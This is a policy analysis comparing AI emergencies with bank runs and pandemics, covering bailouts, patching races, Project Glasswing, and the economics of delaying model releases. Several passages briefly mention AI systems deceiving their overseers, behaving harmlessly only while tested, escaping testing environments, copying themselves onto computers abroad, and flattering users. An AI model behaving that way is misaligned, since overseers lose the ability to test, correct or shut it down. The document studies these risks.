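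A fallback model provider looks more promising. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when banks and investors depend on a few AI suppliers in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Developing a large model costs so much that few competitors can enter, and a bank whose supplier suffers a software fault or a ransomware attack would find it expensive to switch. The suppliers are also likely to be outside the reach of financial regulators, and often in another country. Providers of other critical services, such as payments, have long posed the same problem, but financial regulators know those firms well.

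Software is easy to copy, so a fallback model can serve many users at once if there are enough computers to run it. A bank could even keep an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. But the fallback may share the fault. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, note that financial firms buy AI from the same few vendors, which train similar systems on overlapping data. Systems from different vendors may therefore react to news in the same way at almost the same moment. Cecchetti and colleagues add that people abandon algorithms quickly after seeing them make mistakes. A flaw in one model could therefore start a run on the others, including the fallback, and nobody could prove the fallback sound as quickly as a bank can hand over collateral. A fallback would work well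 during an outage at one supplier but poorly against a flaw that several suppliers share.

Government technical teams already exist in a modest form. The US Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency oversee a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Experts are scarce, and no government can train more in a week. If attackers hit hundreds of organisations on the same day, the teams would have to choose which ones to help. The teams can restore systems but can't undo the theft of data.

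A public guarantee is the candidate closest to what central banks do, since a government can promise almost any sum of money. A guarantee to cover the harm that AI models cause could compensate victims, but it could not prevent the harm, because fear doesn't cause it as it does a bank run. It would also weaken developers' reasons to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument to a House committee in September 2026, when he urged lawmakers to refuse AI companies any exemption from liability. FedScoop reported that not all of the industry's requests were for such an exemption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety with one another, whereas OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm.

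The administration's position may be less firm than Bessent's. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's critical article *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Even without such limits, no company can pay more than it has. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has said that AI companies should ask the government to nationalise them. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, takes his reasoning to be that their potential liabilities are too large for private investors to bear. After a large enough disaster, taxpayers might pay even if the government had never promised a bailout.

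### Rescuing a company and stopping a model

Whether a government should rescue an AI company that runs out of money is a real lending question. It became a public dispute in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "guarantee" could lower the cost of financing its data centres and let it borrow more. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that she replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips. She retracted the remark within hours, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Gizmodo. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout because other companies would take the place of any that failed, as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*.

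The guarantee that Friar described would have been a subsidy rather than last-resort lending, because it would have made borrowing cheaper in good times so that a company could borrow more. Bagehot's lender acts in a panic, charges a high rate and lends to sound firms.

The "too big to fail" argument is more serious. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that there is no parallel between technology companies and banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. But in October 2026 the investor Steve Eisman, who had bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, said he thought the US would immediately go into recession if OpenAI went bankrupt, though he was not predicting a bankruptcy (Asianet Newsable, *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*).

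Figures from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability support Eisman, at least on the links between AI and the rest of finance. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that borrowers had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, five times the amount in all of 2023. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related businesses, and that seven big technology companies could owe more than $3 trillion in obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve thought those companies might absorb losses and protect everyone else, but also that their own exposure might be much larger than it looked. Bessent had played down the idea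 of a "systemic" risk in October (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

Even if the links are that strong, the government should not necessarily lend to the AI company. If customers do not pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centres, a loan only postpones the shortfall. In practice, it would be hard to tell such a shortfall from a panic among investors. According to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company with about $50 billion of debt, approached 18% in November 2026. A lender would have had to decide whether investors were panicking or had correctly judged that CoreWeave could not repay. The collateral would not have shown which was true, because much of its value is in specialised chips that age quickly. Mint notes that some of the technology companies'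 guarantees depend on what those chips will fetch later.

Private companies have started to act as guarantors. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, might guarantee a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia would then be the kind of private insurer that Diamond warned about. If demand for AI collapsed, it would lose sales just as its guarantees came due.

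Under Bagehot's rule, a central bank would let an insolvent AI company fail but lend to sound banks caught up in the panic. A resolution drafted by House Democrats in October 2026 is stricter. As described in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it would deny extra funds to AI companies and to financial institutions facing insolvency or collapse because of AI, and would support the people harmed instead. Congress might regret denying funds to institutions facing collapse, since a sound bank can collapse in a run.

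Emergency lending does not help to stop a dangerous model. It is meant to keep a firm running, whereas a dangerous model has to be shut down, and even a developer with plenty of cash can have one. The nearest equivalent to a shutdown in banking is the suspension of withdrawals. The threat of suspension calms depositors because it changes their plans, but the threat of a shutdown gives a thief who has copied a model's weights no reason to return them.

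Money does matter in some cases. A developer with large debts may keep selling a model that it ought to withdraw, and a bridging loan could make withdrawal affordable. The loan would need a high interest rate so that it didn't reward companies for building dangerous models. Bankruptcy could also cause an emergency, since creditors might sell the developer's model weights.

### A cyberattack that starts a bank run

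Central banks could already act as lender of last resort in one kind of AI emergency, a bank panic set off by a cyberattack. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a bank and its customers cannot reach their accounts. As the news spreads, customers of other banks might withdraw their money as a precaution, and their withdrawals would prompt more. Central banks can create the money to lend to these banks, whose own loans are as good as they were the day before. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 survey of 23 market contacts, 43% named cyberattacks as a risk to financial stability, up from 20% in the spring. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, met bank chief executives about the cyber risks of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

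Speed is the main worry. In their Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because the systems that manage banks' cash would all react at once. They doubt that the Basel III liquidity rule, which is based on money flowing out over 30 days, would still protect banks. Cecchetti and colleagues also ask whether central banks' lending facilities could respond fast enough.

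Bank runs had become much faster even without such systems. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. It could not move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time, and regulators closed it.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities set up automated facilities to release cash while the banks' systems are still deciding whether to run. This is reasonable if banks pledge the collateral in advance, so that somebody has valued it before the panic. An automatic lender that had to judge a bank's soundness in minutes would be easier to fool, and an attacker might try to trigger it. Lending would also fail if an attack had corrupted the bank's records, because the bank might not know whom to pay even if it had enough cash.

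### Committing more than enough, early

Many officials concluded from 2008 that a government should commit more money than it expects to need, and do so early. Diamond's example supports this view. If the central bank promised $20 when the 75 patient depositors might demand $96, the bank could raise at most $88 in total, even by selling everything it had left. The run would go ahead and use up the $20. A promise of $96 stops the run, so the larger promise may cost less.

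The US guarantee for money-market funds in September 2008 worked this way. The Treasury paid no claims under it and collected about $1.2 billion in fees. A promise of support was not enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the US mortgage market, because their losses were real. In July 2008 Congress gave the Treasury broad powers to support them, which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson hoped he would not need to use. By 7 September the government had taken control of both companies. The 2009 bank stress tests came with a similar promise of public capital, and they helped because most of the banks turned out to be sound.

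The lesson therefore applies to a bank run that an AI system sets off, and to sound lenders in a collapse of AI investment. If an AI supplier fails, only the advice to act early clearly applies. A bank can sign a contract with a second supplier and practise switching in advance, but spare computing capacity costs money even when idle.

In a financial crisis, officials can promise more support than is needed because an unused guarantee costs the government almost nothing. If they respond to a capability discovery by making a developer withdraw a model that turns out to be safe, its users lose the service at once. Announcing a guarantee also calms depositors, whereas if officials announced that a model can find serious flaws in banking software, thieves would learn which model to steal. Officials could still prepare early by settling who has the legal power to act and by hiring experts, neither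 of which requires revealing what a particular model can do.

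## What a vaccine does, and whether AI could have one

A virus, unlike a bank run, spreads whether or not people are afraid, so a remedy has to protect their bodies or break the chain of infection. A dangerous AI model is closer to the virus in this respect, and some AI countermeasures resemble a vaccine.

### Herd immunity in numbers

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case leads to only R0 × (1 − *p*) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, so *p* must be larger than 1 − 1/R0, which is called the herd-immunity threshold. With an R0 of 3, the threshold is 67%, because at least two of the three people each case would have infected must be immune. It is 80% at an R0 of 5 and 95% at an R0 of 20, according to *Herd Immunity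 to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*.

Most vaccines block only some transmission. To find the coverage needed, *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the herd immunity threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. If R0 is 3 and the vaccine blocks 90% of transmission, about 74% of people need it. If R0 is 5 and the vaccine blocks 60%, the formula gives 133%, so no level of coverage is enough. Even if everyone had the vaccine, each case would infect two others on average (5 × 0.4).

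COVID-19 was closer to the second example, but its vaccines were still very valuable. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* uses a model to estimate that they prevented 19.8 million deaths in a year, more than half of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The vaccines protected people strongly against severe disease and only mildly against infection. *Population-level implications of the Israeli booster campaign to curtail COVID-19 resurgence* (Gavish et al., 2022) estimates that direct protection of people who had received a booster accounted for about 73% of the fall in severe cases and about 54% of the fall in all cases.

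An AI countermeasure could likewise be useful without stopping an attack from spreading. A hospital with good backups may still be hit by ransomware, but it can restore its records.

### What made the vaccines possible

Several features of COVID-19 made it a good target for a vaccine:

- **A fixed target.** The virus enters cells using its spike protein. While studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, researchers had learned how to hold a similar protein in the shape that the immune system needs to see. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the genome.
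- **One product for everyone.** People's immune systems are similar enough for the same injection to work in almost any country.
- **Lasting protection.** A course of injections protected people for months, and for longer against severe disease than against infection.
- **A measurable effect.** About 43,000 volunteers in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial received either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 who then caught COVID-19, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of about 95%. The trial produced an answer within months because the virus was already spreading where the volunteers lived.

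COVID-19 did not fully have all these features. The vaccines' target changed enough in the Omicron variant to weaken protection against infection, and immunity faded, so people needed boosters.

Among AI countermeasures, a software patch comes closest to having these features. It repairs a specific flaw, works on every computer running the same version of the software, and lasts as long as nobody removes it. Anyone can test it by trying the old attack again. But a patch doesn't always prevent harm, and the WannaCry attack did a lot of it even though a patch was available.

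### WannaCry

The US National Security Agency had known for years about a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files. It kept the flaw secret and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it for spying. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which gave criminals a working method of attack.

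The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. Each infected computer scanned its own network and random internet addresses for other machines with the flaw. The ransom was $300 in Bitcoin, later $600. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, and estimates of the cost run as high as $4 billion. Britain's National Health Service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

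Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, noticed that the program contacted a web address that nobody owned. He bought the address for about $11 to track the infections. The program was written to stop if the address replied, so his purchase unexpectedly halted the main wave within hours of its start. Microsoft also released a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

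The patch worked, but many owners had not installed it. In March and April, the health service's digital agency had told hospitals to install it. Some organisations ran old equipment that was hard to update, and others had not got round to it. In June 2017 another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw along with stolen passwords. A White House assessment put its cost at more than $10 billion.

Herd immunity works against a computer worm, but the threshold can be very high. If each infected computer would otherwise infect 50 others, owners have to patch 98% of machines before the outbreak shrinks. Herd immunity doesn't protect against a criminal who picks victims one at a time, because an unpatched hospital is just as exposed even if every other hospital has the patch.

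### The race between patch and exploit

Whether a patch helps depends on how many owners install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. In an invented example, owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 14 days, so the share still exposed after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/14). The table also shows the exposed share if they patch twice as fast.

| Day on which attackers have a working exploit | Still exposed, halving every 14 days | Still exposed, halving every 7 days |
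|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 14 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 23% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.3% |

Patching twice as fast reduces the share of systems exposed from 23% to 5% if attackers need a month to write an exploit, but only from 91% to 82% if they need two days. If AI cuts that time to a couple of days, somewhat faster patching will not make up for it.

Real patching is slower than the 14-day example, at least for flaws that attackers already use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists such flaws, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records for them. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024 and 25% in the invented example. About 9% had no prospect of repair in the near term. The median repair still took nine days, but the number of instances had grown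 by 78% in a year. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, though his company, Qualys, has an interest in selling it. CyberScoop reported that Verizon's own figures also show repair slowing, with the median time to patch a flaw fully rising from 32 days to 43.

Measures of attackers' speed vary more. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to about minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). This means that attackers on average began a week before a patch existed, when the whole population was exposed. A few secret flaws used for months could pull a mean that low. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, uses a median instead, and found that the time between a flaw's publication and known exploitation had dropped from 120 days to 80. But the share of exploited flaws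 that attackers used on or before publication day fell, from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. So attackers are mostly getting faster, but it is hard to say by how much.

AI's contribution is also unclear. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Attackers never use most flaws. Of about 100,000 disclosed in 2026, VulnCheck knew of 1,363 that had been exploited, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). An organisation that repairs those first gets most of the benefit, if it can identify them.

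CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, but a rushed patch can itself break something. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Officials and security experts suspected that rushed patches had contributed to a series of outages at airlines, banks and offices in November 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

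However, the two best-documented outages are weak evidence for this. Microsoft traced the 12 November failure of Microsoft 365 to a defect in a July fix, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Engineers had rolled out the fix over several weeks, and it ran for more than three months without trouble. Their load tests had mostly used weaker machines, on which the defect did not show. The US aviation regulator, which stopped flights the next day, blamed its telecommunications equipment and found no sign of an AI-related cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

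The Microsoft outage still shows that even a slow and careful rollout can fail. It lasted almost 24 hours and disrupted hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' surgeries and other health services. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). If that is right, this accident cost more than the highest usual estimate for WannaCry. Officials who order everyone to patch overnight would be taking a risk of similar size.

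### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to the Linux Foundation and companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools (Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists the main partners). OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, in May, and in September it limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

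Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. How many were fixed depended on who was responsible for the software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. It reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

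By November the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this a "staggering failure".

That is probably too harsh. The ledger appears to cover only the open-source scans, and Mozilla alone has fixed more flaws than the whole ledger marks as fixed. Garrity himself counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic had discovered, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Many findings may also be unimportant or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity. But bad reports are still a drawback of the method,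 because checking them takes time. Some programmes that pay for bug reports have closed under the load, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but people may have repaired the important flaws before attackers could use them. A vaccine trial can distinguish between such explanations because it has a placebo group, but we can't observe what would have happened without Project Glasswing.

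Early access also protects some organisations before others. Partners initially worked under confidentiality terms, but Anthropic later relaxed these so that partners could warn outsiders, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A small hospital without access to the model still needs its suppliers to send it a patch and someone to install it.

Giving defenders early access to a model works for software because finding a flaw helps them repair it. Early access would help much less in biology. If a model could guide an amateur to a biological weapon, giving it to vaccine researchers a few months early might help them design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

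### Withdrawal, safeguards, computing power and alignment research

Withdrawing a model can work much faster than a vaccine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and it began restoring the previous version three days later. The fix reached all users because they did not have to install anything. Such a rollback requires a safe earlier version and a developer that still controls every copy of the model.

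Artex, an open-source tool that turns any large language model into a system for hacking, shows what happens without that control. Its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, then removed it after criminals had used it. In November, the FBI warned that copies and modified versions were still spreading and that some intrusions took less than three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). An open-weight model cannot be recalled either, because people can keep and share the copies they have downloaded.

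Safeguards on use include refusals, filters that block dangerous requests, and identity checks for users who need fewer restrictions. A developer can change them for all its customers at once. But they protect only that developer's model, and a criminal with a tool like Artex can switch to another model. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. The effect of safeguards is also hard to measure, because a developer can count the requests it blocked but not the people who went elsewhere.

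Cutting off computing power is closer to quarantine than to vaccination. Officials can ask a cloud provider to switch off a system without knowing why it is dangerous, which is an advantage early in an emergency. This works best against a system that needs many specialised chips in a known place. A provider could not switch off a smaller model running on the attacker's own machines, and other customers might lose services if the provider could not isolate the dangerous system. The protection ends when the system gets computing power elsewhere.

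Automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to find and correct cases in which a model behaves against its developer's intentions, might offer something more like a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that this kind of research had mitigated ten target failures. The result is encouraging for failures that researchers can name and measure, because they have a fixed target and can tell whether the remedy works, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. Also, in the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the model is almost able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, so they could not safely rely on its research into its own faults.

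### Emergencies with a partial vaccine

The closest equivalent to a vaccine is a patch for a known software flaw, which protects whoever installs it. Backups limit the damage for those who don't, although Kutscher warns that ransomware groups now attack backups too. A fault in a model that only its developer runs may have a remedy better than a vaccine, because the developer can restore an older version for everyone.

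A biological attack planned with the help of AI would cause an actual epidemic, so a vaccine could counter it. But the vaccine would come late. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass a large trial was authorised 326 days after the genome was published. Vaccine researchers hope to cut this to about 100 days, but an attacker might choose a pathogen for which that is difficult.

If a developer discovers that its model can threaten software, giving defenders early access is a partial remedy. For most other dangerous capabilities, the developer can only keep the model secure and unreleased. Nothing comparable to a vaccine exists if thieves have already copied the weights, or if a system has escaped control and copied itself onto computers in several countries. No product makes every computer unable to run such a copy, so providers would have to find and switch off the machines one by one.

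### Paying before the need is certain

Governments bought COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six candidates and paid for manufacturing while trials were still running. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Two of the six had US authorisation by the end of the year.

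Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate vaccine had an independent 40% chance of success. Backing six instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least one vaccine from 40% to about 95% (1 − 0.6^6). Factories built for vaccines that failed were a small loss compared with another few months of the pandemic.

Vaccine contracts could name the disease, the product and the test the product had to pass. Governments can't order a patch for a flaw that nobody has found, but they can pay in advance for people to test and install patches, for spare equipment, and for backups that attackers cannot reach. Project Glasswing suggests that money is needed more for repair than for discovery. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source security project to help maintainers sort through reports, but the backlog has continued to grow.

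Wilkinson and colleagues recommend investing before a crisis in ways to shut down models, "circuit breakers" and systems for distributing patches, and funding public institutes to respond. Most of this would be useful in several kinds of emergency, so governments do not have to guess which one will come. But readiness can decay. A shutdown procedure may not work if nobody has tried it since the company rebuilt its systems. The funding therefore has to continue, whereas a dose of vaccine is a single purchase.

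Advance funding for alignment research is harder to design. Governments could support several methods, as they supported several vaccines, but if the laboratories all train similar models in similar ways, a single hidden fault might defeat every method at once. A purchase contract would also need a test of success that a deceptive model could not pass, and researchers do not yet have one. The earlier research on the MERS spike protein is a better precedent than the vaccine contracts. Public funders paid for it years before COVID-19 appeared, when they could not yet specify the product that would use it.

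## Decisions under irreversible harm and against an opponent that adapts

A government that bought a failed vaccine lost money but could still buy another, whereas a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back. Since the 1970s, economists have studied irreversible choices and found that waiting can be worth more than acting now, even when acting now looks worthwhile on average.

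### The option value of waiting

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work the economist Claude Henry published the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that the owner can clear for farming now or leave standing for the time being. An owner who waits can still clear the forest later, but clearing it now can't be undone. If research will soon show whether the forest contains valuable genetic information, an owner who clears it now gives up the chance to use the answer. The value of keeping that chance is the option value of waiting. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and more information is on the way.

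The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now is worth +10 to the developer's country if it is safe and −60 if it is dangerous. Releasing it after a delay is worth 2 less in either case, because people go without the model in the meantime. Never releasing it is worth 0.

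| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −60 | +3.0 |
| Wait, and find out which it is | +8 | 0 | +7.2 |
| Wait, and find out nothing | +8 | −62 | +1.0 |
| Release now, when withdrawal limits the loss to 5 | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

A developer that compares only releasing now with never releasing would release, since +3 is better than 0. Waiting is better still, at 7.2, because the developer can then release the model only if it is safe. The option value is the difference between waiting and releasing now, 4.2. Releasing now would be better only if the chance of danger were below about 3%.

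If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now can be better than waiting. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But withdrawal stops only future harm, and someone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon still has them. In the example, releasing such a model is better than waiting only if the harm done before withdrawal is less than 18.

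Waiting is a bad choice if decision-makers learn nothing from it. Gan (2026) similarly argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a pause in AI development is valuable only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Nobody has measured how quickly research does this. A pause also does not remove the danger from models already in use.

An imperfect test can still justify waiting. If a test never raised a false alarm but caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth +4.1. A test that caught a third of them would just about justify the delay. That is a low standard when testing for ordinary faults, but perhaps not when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

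### When a rival releases anyway

Now suppose a developer in another country releases a similar model during the wait, and any hidden danger in one model is also in the other. If the models are dangerous, the loss of 60 happens whatever the first developer does. Waiting is then worth only 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = +1.2, so releasing now is better.

If the rival releases with probability *r*, waiting is worth 7.2 − 6*r* and remains the better choice as long as *r* is below 70%. If the rival would also take business worth 5 from the first country, the limit falls to 40%. The world as a whole loses nothing when customers switch suppliers, so in this respect a country or company has more reason to hurry than the world does.

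Much therefore depends on whether the rival can catch up before the tests are finished. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a rival that is six months behind. The rival would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less spreads as the gap closes. In that case, a three-month test would be fairly safe.

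A long pause is harder to sustain, even if both countries agree to it. The supply of computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed work after 24 months could catch up in less than six months. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a voluntary agreement can hold for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. The payoffs are assumed, so these figures are useful mainly for showing the direction of each factor's effect.

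### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it by then will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

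In one numerical example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology will ever cause one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

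In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. Faster improvement should slow adoption, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement should speed up adoption instead. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

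The model leaves out rival countries and assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information would arrive over time whatever the decision. The case for waiting is weaker if people learn mostly by using the technology. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, what a company learns from using a system in production can outweigh the value of waiting.

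Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They recommend a cap on how far a technology can advance in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence comes in. They also write that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. That was a fair reading in June 2026. Since then, OpenAI's models have escaped their testing environments, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* links this to the companies' growing alarm. Learning by doing works well when mistakes are small, but it should not be how anyone finds out whether a model can help start an epidemic.

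### Releases and thefts that nobody can reverse

The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 also did irreversible harm. People died in the pandemic, the virus is still circulating, and workers who lost their jobs after 2008 did not get back the years they spent out of work. But officials could reverse many of their own decisions, for example by lifting a lockdown, collecting on a loan or letting a guarantee expire.

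Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer gives up control in a single step. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model without the developer's servers. The developer cannot switch those copies off or make their owners install a safer version. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

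Stealing a model's weights has the same result as releasing them publicly, except that the developer didn't choose it and may not notice, because the original file is still there. A bank can sometimes freeze a stolen payment, and it can replace the money, but police who seize a thief's computer cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists.

A stolen or published model doesn't stay equally dangerous forever. The largest models need many specialised chips, which limits who can run them. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to criminals as owners repair those flaws, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen hardly goes out of date.

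Even if a developer keeps its model closed, a comparable open-weight one usually follows within months. The research organisation Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor. On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. The practical gap may be larger, because closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

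So a developer that discovers a dangerous cyber capability may have about half a year before a similar capability is available to everyone, and it cannot extend that time by keeping its own model closed. In the release example, a rival is unlikely to release anyway during a two-month test but likely to do so during a year-long one. Defenders also need to use the time well. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update.

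### Three kinds of opponent

Officials in 2008 faced opponents of a sort. Speculators looked for the weakest bank and sold its shares short, betting that the price would fall. US regulators banned short selling in nearly 800 financial companies for about three weeks, but prices kept falling. But speculators wanted money, so officials could change their behaviour by changing which bets were profitable. Once investors believed that the government would provide enough capital, a bet on a bank's collapse was likely to lose money.

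A virus adapts through natural selection, as variants that spread better among immune people become more common. Omicron did this. An AI emergency may involve opponents who can also plan, which a virus can't. They might study a hospital's defences, wait for a holiday weekend to attack, or behave harmlessly until a test is over.

People who misuse a model look for its weakest point. If a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts to get dangerous help, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). The 10% chance of danger in the release example is therefore not fixed in the way that the chance of a mechanical fault might be, because after a release, people who want to do harm will work to find whatever danger is there.

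Rival firms and states usually don't want the harm, but they may exploit a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. When the risk is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. It reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

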